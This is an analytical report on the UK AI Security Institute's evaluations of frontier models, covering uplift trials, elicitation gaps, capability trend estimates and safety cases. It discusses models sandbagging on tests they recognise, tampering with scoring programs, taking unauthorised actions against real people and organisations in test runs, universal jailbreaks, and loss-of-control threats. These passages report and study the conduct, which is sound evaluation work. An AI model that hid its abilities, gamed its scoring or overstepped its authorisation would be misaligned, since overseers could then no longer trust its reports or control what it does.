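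Randomisation makes this better evidence about the effect of AI help than any written test of a model's knowledge. Chance decided who received the help, so the help is the likely reason for any difference between the groups. The comparison also uses the right baseline, because a novice without a chatbot still has a search engine. Counting only the successes in the AI group would credit the model with work that people could have done anyway.

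The trial found no evidence that the models of the time turned novices into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out modest help because so few people in either group completed the task. Four of 77 people succeeded with AI and five of 76 without it, so one or two more successes would have reversed the order. A 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better, which is consistent with AI doubling the completion rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was large enough to rule out chance.

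The finding still contrasts with the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement two months earlier that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. Both can be true, since help with one procedure may not be enough for a novice to complete a whole sequence. But a minister who had read only the announcement would probably have expected the AI group to do much better.

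The trial's reassuring result should not be applied to network attacks, because in Zero Energy the model did the work itself, without a novice slowing it down. The trial also tested models that are now several generations old, so a body that wanted to rely on it for decisions about 2026 models would need to run it again.

### What a failed test leaves open

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the general limits of such tests. Both are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. They accept that a success establishes a lower bound on what a model can do, but deny that a failure establishes an upper bound, because testers can't tell which abilities they have missed. Conjecture had given the same reason in 2023.

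Their example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit a common kind of memory error in software. The model succeeded in 5 per cent of cases in the original set-up. When another team gave it better tools and a better procedure, it succeeded in 71 per cent of cases at the first attempt and in all of them with several attempts. The difference between what a test draws out and what a model can do is called an elicitation gap. A thousand attempts in the original set-up would have produced a very precise estimate of about 5 per cent without revealing this gap.

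AISI deliberately accepts such a gap in the shorter tasks it uses to track progress, where it allows only 2.5 million tokens and a simple agent so that it can compare models over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under that limit, and it solved the sixth every time once staff removed the limit. AISI allowed 40 times as many tokens on The Last Ones and still expected a larger budget to raise the scores.

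Barnett and Thiergart treat misuse as the easier case. Testers only need to find what an attacker could get a model to do, not everything it can do, so a model failing a test is informative if the testers are better at elicitation than the attackers. Testers can have advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safeguards and the ability to train it further on the dangerous task. They lose those advantages if somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them. A well-resourced foreign intelligence service might also be better at elicitation than the testers.

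This comparison no longer helps if a model pursues its own aims, because the model might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody has a reliable way to measure what such a system would tend to do in a new situation, and that testers can't look for dangers they haven't thought of.

They also doubt that tests can forecast what the next model will be able to do. Developers often look for precursor abilities, weaker skills expected to appear before dangerous ones, and assume that they will then have time to react. The dangerous skills might follow too quickly, or appear at the same time. AISI's experience supports this doubt. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told *The Guardian* that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The pass rate went from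 zero for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, with no intermediate results.

A lower bound is enough for many decisions, which is also the reply to Conjecture's objection. The NCSC could tell companies to speed up their repairs because Astra could do at least what it did in Zero Energy. AISI called its result "a floor, not a ceiling", and greater capability would only have made the advice more urgent. Barnett and Thiergart largely agree, saying that tests can show the latest point at which someone must act.

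The dispute is therefore about failures. They are right that a failed test can't guarantee safety, but they go a little far in saying that it isn't strong evidence of inability, because that depends on how hard the testers tried. If well-equipped specialists fail for months, that is good evidence that an ordinary criminal won't succeed next week. Ten failed runs with a simple agent are much weaker evidence. This matters much more for inability arguments in safety cases, which rest on failures, than for warnings to defenders, which rest on successes.

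### Models that recognise the test, and models that cheat

More effort from testers won't close the gap if the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart describe how a model might do this when it recognises a test of hacking ability. Developers would then protect a dangerous model as though it were harmless. A simulated network with no real users is probably not hard to recognise.

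Training the model on examples of the task may reveal a hidden ability. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work for known kinds of software flaw, but nobody can supply training examples of a technique that no human has discovered. Zero Energy, where the models devised new techniques, suggests this limit is no longer a distant problem. Sandbagging can't explain a success, so it casts no doubt on Astra's scores. It is another reason to be cautious about Sol's failures, though AISI's results show no particular sign of it.

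Whether a model recognises a test matters in a different way when testers are studying its behaviour rather than its capabilities. A model that detects the test may behave well only during the test. It may also act more recklessly if it mistakes a real system for part of the test. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, a sensible precaution given that it found agents acting against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a different challenge.

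Cheating makes a model's performance hard to score. METR, a research non-profit, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. In June 2026 it published three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol instead of one because the estimate depended on how it counted the runs in which the model had cheated. It did not consider the figures robust.

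How testers count cheating can determine whether a model crosses a risk threshold. In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at a task, solves it honestly in four, fails in three, and in the other three gets the answer by tampering with the scoring program. If the testers count cheating as failure, the success rate is 40 per cent. If they count it as success, the rate is 70 per cent. If they discard those runs, it is four out of seven, or 57 per cent. All three calculations are correct, but the model would exceed a risk threshold of 50 per cent only under the second and third methods.

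In a hacking test, it isn't obvious what counts as cheating. AISI wants to measure whether models can find ways in that the designers overlooked, and it counted the Zero Energy runs as solved even though its own networking mistake had helped the models. Tampering with the scoring program may also show skill at attacking software, but it doesn't show whether the model could have completed the assigned attack. Testers can deal with this by publishing honest successes, failures and cheated runs separately, and by deciding before the test which will count towards a threshold.

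## Measuring how fast the newest systems advance: AISI's trends reporting

The Zero Energy results showed what two models could do in late 2026. To measure how quickly such abilities arrive, AISI has to test successive generations of models. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), AISI's rule was to pick systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art in general-purpose ability. It still used training computing power as one guide, because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable.

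This rule suits a body that wants to follow the frontier, because a chart of the best score so far changes only when a model beats the record. But AISI admitted that the rule could miss other risky systems, and three gaps are easy to see.

- **Cheaper models.** DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about five months behind the best closed models at specific hacking skills. On tasks that it and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, AISI put the cost at $12.50 a task for Opus and $0.28 for V4-Pro. A criminal could try about 45 such tasks with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus.
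- **Narrow tools.** A model that designs proteins could matter for biological weapons even if it can't write an essay, but it would never qualify under a rule about general-purpose ability. AISI has since studied such models separately.
- **Products built on a model.** A model can do more once a company connects it to a search engine or better agent software. AISI's 2024 plan was to retest after such changes, but as a future improvement.

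The record of past scores also helps AISI decide which new models need its specialists' time. Automated tests take a few days. If a model scores worryingly higher than the previous best one, staff spend another week or two examining it more closely, and a large jump can justify several weeks of expert probing.

### The report of December 2025

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on two years of tests on more than 30 systems. It covered chemistry and biology, network attacks, the ability to work without human help, safeguards, loss of human control, open models and effects on society. For most tests, staff ran each task ten times per model.

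Some of the largest rises were in work that models do alone. In late 2023 the best models completed under 5 per cent of the software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 the figure was 42 per cent. Between early 2023 and summer 2025, the best success rate rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent on simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself onto other computers.

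On open-ended biology questions, models scored about 40 per cent below experts with doctorates in 2022 and about 60 per cent above them in 2025. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But that study assessed written plans, and the randomised trial of February 2026 found no comparable advantage in the laboratory.

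AISI used universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer many kinds of harmful request, to break the safeguards of every system it tested. A specialist needed ten minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later.

Some of the findings are single measurements rather than trends. For example, AISI surveyed 2,028 people in Britain and found that a third had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year. AISI would have to repeat the survey to show a trend.

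Most charts identify models only by letters or dots. AISI wrote that it wanted to show overall progress without ranking particular models or developers. Anonymity may also have helped because companies that lend their models voluntarily would not be named beside a bad score, though AISI did not give that as a reason.

### How test scores become a doubling time

The report estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, and described this as an upper bound. In February 2026 AISI shortened the estimate to 4.7 months.

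To get such a figure, staff first assign each task the time it would take a human expert. They run each model on all the tasks and estimate its time horizon at a chosen success rate, such as 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Finally, they plot the horizons of the best models against time and fit a curve of the form

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then and d is the doubling time in months.

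The curve is based on few models, so one unusual model could distort it. AISI checked this by leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check can't detect errors in the task times themselves. If experts overestimated every task by the same proportion, every horizon would be too long but the doubling time wouldn't change. An error mainly in the long tasks would change it, and AISI's estimate is vulnerable to this because it has only six tasks of eight hours or more and few timings of people doing them.

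These tasks also have a low token limit. AISI found in 2026 that raising such limits changes how fast the frontier appears to advance. Newer models benefit most from a higher limit, so the curve probably understates the pace of progress.

### What the choice of period does to the advice

Task length grows almost sixfold in a year if it doubles every 4.7 months, but less than threefold if it doubles every eight months.

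Much of the difference may come from the starting date. The eight-month estimate accompanied a chart that went back to early 2023, while the 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. An independent study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research shows the same effect, with a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

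Suppose the best model can now complete hacking tasks that would take an expert one hour, and ministers want rules in place before a model can complete one that would take an expert a 40-hour week. The last column of the table shows how long they would have.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 1-hour to 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times | 52 months |
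| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 43 months |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 30 months |
| AISI, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 25 months |

If a law takes two years to draft and pass, ministers who believe the last row must start at once, while those who believe the first could consult for two years beforehand and still finish in time. For a plan covering the next year or two, the recent period is the better guide because it reflects how developers build models now, but its estimate is less certain because it rests on fewer models.

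Models improved more quickly in 2026 than even the faster curve predicted. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a 16-minute horizon, which would reach eight hours in about August 2027 if it doubled every 4.7 months. By May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, every time. Six tasks are a small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best model at hacking when it came out. But even if the best model then had twice its horizon, the curve would have reached eight hours only in March 2027. AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 marked a new, faster trend or a single jump.

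Officials can still plan with such a curve if they consider the consequences of an error. A hospital loses little if it repairs known flaws a year before it has to. Replacing its whole network early is expensive, so uncertainty about the date is a real problem there. The revisions are also a reason to leave the numerical threshold out of the Act and let ministers or a regulator update it. A threshold chosen in late 2025 on the eight-month estimate would have needed changing within months.

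### How long defenders have

The gap between closed and open-weight models matters more directly for defence. To measure it, AISI gives an open-weight model a set of hacking tasks, finds the closed model that performs about as well and counts the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from February on 70 short tasks, a gap of four months. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a gap of nearly seven months. AISI's tests of open models from the first nine months of 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

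The Trends Report's earlier range of four to eight months came from other organisations' tests of general ability and software work, so it can't serve as the previous point in the same series.

If the current gap between open and closed models holds, an open-weight model would match the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports AISI's view that this could happen some time in 2027. AISI acknowledged a weakness in the estimate: the open models had caught up with closed models from before the jump of April 2026, and nobody knew whether they would repeat that jump as quickly. AISI and its American counterpart tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July and found it significantly behind the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*,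 2026).

### Objections to putting trends first

A trend can improve while a dangerous model is on sale, so a trend line isn't enough to decide whether to release a particular model. In the Trends Report, AISI compared two recent frontier models from different companies. Staff needed 30 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one and roughly ten times as long for the other. An average of the two would look respectable, but a criminal would use the model that was easier to jailbreak.

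AISI also didn't tell readers which company had the weaker safeguards, though it knew. A business choosing between the two models couldn't use the finding, and the company with the weaker safeguards faced no public pressure to improve them. AISI has good reason to withhold a name while a flaw is still open to attack, but not after the developer has had time to fix it. Its later practice suggests that voluntary access doesn't require permanent anonymity. In September 2026 AISI named GPT-6 Astra when it reported that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Naming models after a fixed delay would answer most of this objection.

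Saturation is harder to fix. When models solve nearly every task, testers know that the limit lies higher but can no longer measure the rate of progress. AISI's short hacking tasks had almost reached this point by May 2026. Zero Energy took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, models' horizons more than double in five months. A test that is just too hard for models when staff start building it will be within their reach when it is finished, so staff have to design for models well beyond the current ones. That requires a forecast, and progress in 2026 exceeded AISI's forecasts even though the institute kept raising them, as cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports.

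The strongest models AISI can see may also lag behind the strongest that exist. In a letter to the prime minister published on 30 November 2026, the institute warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them, according to Inc. Russia. A chart based on public releases would omit those models or record them late.

These are good reasons not to rely on trends alone, but the series is worth keeping because capability tests and safety cases depend on it. A threshold is useful only if it lies above what widely available models can already do, or if the government is prepared to act against those models as well. To choose one, officials need to know what current models can do and roughly when the next ones will arrive.

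A developer might argue that its new model adds little risk because criminals can already get equivalent help from a free one. To check this claim, the evaluation body needs to have tested both models under comparable conditions.

Repeated measurement can also reveal a slow deterioration that a review of one model would probably miss. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that let a monitoring system catch an AI agent misbehaving. Many were weakening across the frontier models that AISI tested before release, some faster than the researchers expected. A developer whose safety case relies on monitoring would need to know this, even if its current monitor still works.

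The reply shows that a government needs the measurements, but its own staff needn't make all of them. METR's public data on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to AISI's figure for hacking, and AISI used outside data for its first estimate of the open-weight gap. A small evaluation body could take public measurements from such groups and keep its own staff for work that outsiders can't easily do, such as testing models before release and running tests that depend on classified information.

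## Arguing that a model is safe: AISI's safety case programme

Ministers can use a trend line to estimate when a dangerous ability will become common, but a developer with a finished model needs to know whether that model is safe enough for the way it will be sold. In 2024 AISI began a research programme on safety cases, the documents in which developers would argue that a model is safe enough.

### An idea from reactors, railways and aircraft

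Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains why other industries copied it. Regulators of energy, petrochemicals and transport used to give companies design rules to follow. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could obey every rule without examining whether its plant as a whole was safe. Under the newer system, the company itself must argue that the plant is safe, and in nuclear power and on the railways a regulator must accept that argument before granting a licence. The Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for all the equipment it buys. In *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), AISI borrowed the ministry's definition, which asks for "a compelling, comprehensible, and valid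 case" supported by evidence.

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "Releasing this model through our paid service does not create an unacceptable risk of network attacks." It then states who can use the model, with which safeguards, and how long the argument is meant to hold. In an example by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for one year of improvements in prompting and tools, and has to write a new case once real improvements exceed that allowance. The writer then breaks the top claim into sub-claims narrow enough to check, attaches evidence to each and explains why the evidence is sufficient. Finally, the writer and others search for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

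Reviewers of a safety case are supposed to treat the system as unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. With capability tests, developers usually go ahead unless testers find something alarming.

Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that such evidence is hard to produce. Most practitioners think safety cases work. Their opinion is some evidence, but people who write safety cases for a living aren't fully impartial.

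### Who writes, who reviews and who decides

The developer writes the case because it knows the system best. A reviewer, ideally from outside the company, looks for mistakes and omissions. Someone with authority over the release then decides whether it goes ahead. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and two other AISI researchers describe a review in which a red team (people whose job is to attack the argument) can send the case back before the decision-maker sees it, and the decision-maker can send it back too. For a voluntary case, the decision-maker is the company's management or board. In a licensed industry, one regulator may both review the case and decide.

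AISI described itself as a hub for safety case research. It would sketch safety cases, bring together people working on them and informally look for flaws in other people's sketches. Its first partners included two AI companies, as well as Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which studies how to contain AI systems that might work against their developers. AISI's researchers wrote that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". They didn't know how to word the top claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument or how far test results generalise. A government that puts safety cases first is therefore paying mainly for research into a method, and will get dependable reviews of actual models only if that research succeeds.

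### From a threat to a test score

The programme's most detailed product is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a template for an inability argument about network attacks. Four of its seven authors worked at AISI and three at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. A developer following the template would have to complete several steps, and the argument could fail at any of them.

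The top claim in Goemans and colleagues' safety case is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They leave others to define "unacceptable", and they expect the definition to be in words because they think nobody can yet measure these risks well enough to compare them with a numerical threshold.

The developer then divides attacks into conventional ones, which it can test for, and novel ones. Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the developer instead promises to watch for novel attacks, to revise the case if one appears and to take the model offline in an emergency. These promises could fail if the damage is done before anyone notices it, or if the developer is unwilling to withdraw a profitable product. If the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model at all.

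For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who uses the AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer needs to test only the easiest risk models, on the assumption that a model unable to help with basic attacks can't help with advanced ones. This assumption is less reasonable for an AI system than for a human trainee, because AI systems may not acquire skills in the order that people do. The developer may also pick the wrong risk models because states keep some attack methods secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national security authorities to fill that gap, which gives a government reviewer a clear advantage over a private one.

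Next, the developer replaces the real attack with proxy tasks that it can score, in this case capture-the-flag challenges that involve finding and exploiting flaws. The model fails if it raises non-experts to the level of the next tier of attacker, cybersecurity apprentices. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, non-experts with only a search engine solve 10, non-experts using the model solve 25, and apprentices solve 40. The model would pass because 25 is below 40, but that result depends on measuring both groups accurately. If the non-experts in the experiment were less determined than real criminals, 25 is too low and the model looks safer than it is. If the apprentices didn't try hard, 40 is too low and the limit is stricter than intended.

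A developer under commercial pressure might also choose tasks that its model is bad at. Separate scores for finding and exploiting flaws may not show what a model can do when it combines the two. Goemans and colleagues recommend that outsiders check the choice of tasks.

In the last step the developer runs the tests and argues that the scores reflect the model's full ability. It may need to test several set-ups, because a skilled attacker could build an agent that does more than the same person could manage in a chat window. For the most demanding risk models, testers are supposed to keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until further effort yields little. Attackers might still know better techniques, and a foreign state might have better training data, such as a private collection of software flaws. To allow for this, the authors propose a conservative threshold, set far enough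 below the dangerous level to absorb a moderate error. The model might also be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on the tests, though in 2024 the authors thought this very unlikely for the models of the day.

The authors acknowledge that two assumptions have no evidence behind them. One is that the developer has thought of every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks. The other is that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only important ways a test can understate a model's ability.

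Another gap in the template matters more now than it did in 2024: it covers whether a model makes attackers more skilled, but not whether it lets them attack more often. A model that taught criminals nothing new but let them attack ten times as many companies could pass, and the AI-assisted attacks in Britain in autumn 2026 came close to this. Goemans and colleagues listed attack volume as a topic for later research, along with AI systems that attack without human help. AISI now uses simulated networks to measure the latter.

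### Capability tests inside the argument

AISI pointed out in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that anyone who cites a capability test to show that a system is safe is already making an inability argument. The template only writes out the reasoning that connects the score to the conclusion. Capability tests and safety cases are therefore partly nested priorities. An inability case needs test results as evidence, and a minister needs the argument to tell what a low score implies for a release.

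The order of work still affects which tests a body builds. If a model never completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, that result would barely help a reviewer check the claim about a non-expert finding flaws in infrastructure, because the simulated attacker already has a foothold and nobody measured what non-experts can do there. Staff who start from the most worrying ability build a simulated attack like this one. If they had started from the safety case, they would have built tests of finding flaws and recruited non-experts and apprentices to attempt them.

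A successful attack shows that a model can be dangerous with little further argument, so AISI could warn network defenders about GPT-6 Astra without a safety case. It would need something like a safety case to reassure anybody that a weaker model is safe.

Capability tests can support only part of a safety case, because much of the case isn't about the model's abilities. A reviewer also has to judge whether the company would notice a new kind of attack and whether it would switch off a product that customers depend on. People who are good at breaking into networks have no special skill in judging either. AISI adds that a full case would cover the company's safety culture and staff training.

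### When the model can do the harm

An inability argument weakens as models improve. AISI advised that confidence in it should fall as scores approach the threshold, because small errors in the tests or the threshold then start to matter. GPT-6 Astra is well past that stage, and after its results on Zero Energy, its developer can't credibly claim that the model would be useless to an attacker if its safeguards were off.

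For such a model the developer needs a different argument, and AISI helped to write one in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, dated 5 June 2025 in AISI's catalogue of its *Safety Cases* papers. The example assumes that the model has the dangerous ability. An imaginary developer has a red team attack an AI assistant's safeguards, estimates how much effort it takes to get past them, and uses the estimate to model how far that effort would deter people from misuse. Because the developer keeps testing after release, it can revise its estimate of the risk as new methods of attack appear.

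The evidence, like that in AISI's Trends Report, is the time a specialist needs to break a model's safeguards. Safeguards that take seven hours to break might deter a curious student but not an organised group, so the developer has to say whom it expects to deter. The evidence can also go out of date suddenly, because if somebody posts a working jailbreak online, everybody else can break the safeguards in a few minutes, even though the model hasn't changed.

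A safeguards argument still includes an inability claim. AISI noted that the developer must show the model isn't capable enough to cause harm intentionally, because filters designed to stop human criminals may not stop a model that is working against its own developer.

AISI started its safety case programme to address the risk of losing human control over AI. In 2024 the institute reasoned that existing models lacked the abilities needed for irreversible loss of control, and that arguments based on capability tests were therefore sufficient. Much more capable models might need other arguments. A developer might show that monitoring and restrictions would contain a model even if it tried to misbehave, or that the model could be trusted not to try. AISI published a sketch of the first kind of argument in January 2025 and one of the second kind in May 2025. The second was based on debate, a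 method in which AI systems argue against each other to help people supervise them.

The claim that capability tests are enough is hard to defend for the strongest models of 2026. Models have become much better at simplified versions of the steps needed to copy themselves, Astra can take over a hardened network, and AISI has found agents acting against real people and organisations during a test. This doesn't prove that any model could permanently escape human control. To do that, a model would also have to pay for computers, keep itself running and withstand attempts to shut it down, and a developer could still argue that current models can't do all of that. But that argument now depends on fewer missing abilities than it did in 2024, and on tests that a model with its own aims might deliberately fail. AISI's reasoning remains sound for weaker models, so an evaluation body could still save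 time by using the 2024 template for them.

### Five claims at 95 per cent

A safety case usually depends on several sub-claims all being true, and a reviewer who is fairly sure of each can be much less sure of the whole. Suppose an inability case needs five:

1. The developer chose the right risk models.
2. The proxy tasks represent them.
3. The threshold is in the right place.
4. The testers drew out the model's full ability.
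5. The company would notice and stop a novel attack.

The reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each of the five claims, but the confidence that all five hold depends on how the doubts are related. If at most one claim can be false, the five doubts of 5 per cent add up to 25 per cent, which leaves 75 per cent confidence overall. If the claims are independent, overall confidence is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. It stays at 95 per cent only if the claims would all fail together. To be sure of 95 per cent overall without knowing how the doubts are related, the reviewer needs 99 per cent confidence in each claim.

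Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did this calculation for a seven-component fragment of the AISI template. Reaching 95 per cent confidence overall required about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, whether they added the doubts or multiplied the probabilities. They thought such confidence would be very hard to achieve, especially for claims about the future, and expected it to be harder still for a complete safety case.

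The 75 per cent is the confidence that this particular argument works, not the probability that the model is safe. A model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is bad. A developer can also offer a second argument. If two independent arguments each have a 75 per cent chance of being sound, the probability that at least one is sound is about 94 per cent. In practice, though, the two would probably share a weakness. A developer arguing both that its model can't plan an attack and that its monitor would catch one may have relied on the same testers and tools for both.

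Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the confidence figures less subjective by having language models act as a panel of experts. Other people can repeat that procedure and get similar answers, but those answers may all be wrong in the same way. The arithmetic is more useful for finding the weakest claim. A reviewer who gives four claims 99 per cent confidence and the claim about novel attacks 70 per cent knows that the developer should do more work on novel attacks, even if both figures are rough.

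### Why put safety cases first

Buhl and colleagues argue that writing the reasoning down exposes gaps in it. Two experts who disagree about a release may find that they agree on the test results and differ only about how good a real attacker's tools would be. A written safety case also makes it easier to work out the effects of a change. In the AISI researchers' example, a company finds a new jailbreak on social media and consults its safety case to learn whether the existing safeguards already account for it.

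Buhl and colleagues also think safety cases suit this industry better than detailed rules. The technology changes quickly and the companies understand it better than any regulator, so rules would soon be out of date. There are few frontier developers, and they can afford to produce safety cases. The drawback is that a regulator has to rely on judgement, which makes decisions less consistent and harder for the public to check, particularly if the case is confidential. They would therefore keep specific rules for well-understood risks. As the frontier advances, regulators could use what they had learned from safety cases to write rules for the older level of capability.

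*Safety Cases* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) connects the method with the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Most leading developers now have a safety framework, a company-wide policy that sets thresholds and promises certain precautions. In a safety case, the developer would have to show that a particular model meets the policy. Buhl, Sett and colleagues would also require the developer to explain why meeting the policy keeps the risk acceptable. This second requirement is more valuable to a government, because a company can comply fully with a framework whose thresholds are too high.

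The first objection to safety cases is that the science is unsettled. AISI itself says that researchers disagree widely about how likely severe risks are and how well particular safety methods work. A safety case can't settle those disagreements, and a tidy diagram might hide them from a minister. Buhl and colleagues accept that decision-makers shouldn't rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust, but they want developers to start writing them now because the methods will improve with practice. That is a reasonable research plan, but release decisions in the next few years will need another basis as well.

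Another problem is that a developer writing a safety case is arguing for its own product. Even an honest author who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to notice the evidence that it is. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who expects writing safety cases to have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers for this reason. He would prefer companies to concentrate on collecting and reporting evidence about risk. An author asked how dangerous a system is probably searches more evenly than one asked to show that it is safe. But somebody must still decide whether to release the model, and will need an argument that links the evidence to the decision.

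The usual remedy is to pay other people to challenge the case. Barrett and colleagues recommend challengers from outside the company whose explicit aim is to find flaws. They need to know as much as the people who wrote the case, and Buhl and colleagues warn that a regulator may have to pay unusually high salaries to hire them. Buhl and colleagues' main lesson from other industries is that errors and confirmation bias can badly affect safety cases when there is no capable reviewer. One of their sources is Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan.

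AISI is better placed than most public bodies to supply such reviewers because it already employs people who test frontier models. However, staff who helped design the inability template may be slow to see a flaw in a case that follows it. A government could reduce this problem by having outside specialists review the first few cases alongside AISI's staff.

### The objection from safety engineering

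Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, make a more basic criticism. They come from safety engineering, the field that developed safety cases, and they support using them for AI. But they argue that AI researchers have adopted the name without most of the method. The usual argument for safety cases is that they have worked well in nuclear power and aviation, which applies to AI only if developers adopt those industries' practices. Otherwise, Feakins and colleagues write, researchers should find another name for presenting evidence at the time of release.

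Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that AI safety cases mostly start with a finished model and argue from its test results, rather than being developed throughout the system's life. An aircraft maker begins its safety case when it begins the design, and the case records how each decision reduced some danger. Engineers consider a plane safe to fly because of those decisions, they write, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want AI developers to justify their earlier choices too, such as whether to remove material on biological weapons from the training data, or whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to follow.

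They would start with hazards, or potential sources of harm. The developer lists them, removes those it can and reduces the likelihood or severity of the rest. In Britain the developer continues until the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", a legal standard that lets it stop once further precautions would cost grossly more than they were worth. A named person then accepts the remaining risk. AI researchers tend to consider only catastrophes, and one influential paper sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model trained towards the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that threshold, and who decides.

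Their other objections are more specific:

- In the AISI template, the claim that a model poses no risk of novel attacks has evidence attached to it but no argument explaining why the evidence supports it.
- Hilton and colleagues discuss a separate safety case for the first stage of training, although a decision made at one stage can cause danger at another.
- Hilton and colleagues also imply that a company's culture matters mainly for models of low capability, when it probably matters more for dangerous ones.
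- Some AI researchers want an opposing "risk case" beside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that its inventors meant the risk case to replace the safety case, and that authorities including the Ministry of Defence have rejected it.

They fear that the result will be "paper safety", a file that confirms a decision already made.

The AI researchers had accepted some of this criticism before Feakins and colleagues wrote. Buhl and colleagues recommended starting the case early in development and updating it after release. Goemans and colleagues included monitoring and an emergency shutdown in their template, and said that their focus on deployment did not mean earlier decisions were unimportant. AISI called the template a proof of concept that left out culture and training. Feakins and colleagues are therefore partly criticising first sketches for being incomplete. They acknowledge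 the passages on earlier stages but find them too brief, and they are right that the detailed work has almost all been on testing finished models.

The criticism about novel attacks is stronger than it first appears, because the developer probably can't supply the missing argument. Monitoring and a shutdown plan are evidence that the developer would respond to a novel attack, but not that the model can't carry one out. The developer should instead defend the weaker claim that it would catch such attacks before they did unacceptable damage.

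The comparison with aircraft is less convincing. An aircraft engineer can calculate how a thicker part changes the load that a wing will bear. AI developers don't understand their models well enough to calculate how removing certain documents from the training data will change what a model can do, so they have to test it. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for an AI model than for a wing, and the safety case has to rely more on tests. The record should still be included, because a reviewer who knew that a developer had removed the dangerous material would have some grounds, beyond the test scores, for believing that the model failed a biology test because it lacked the knowledge.

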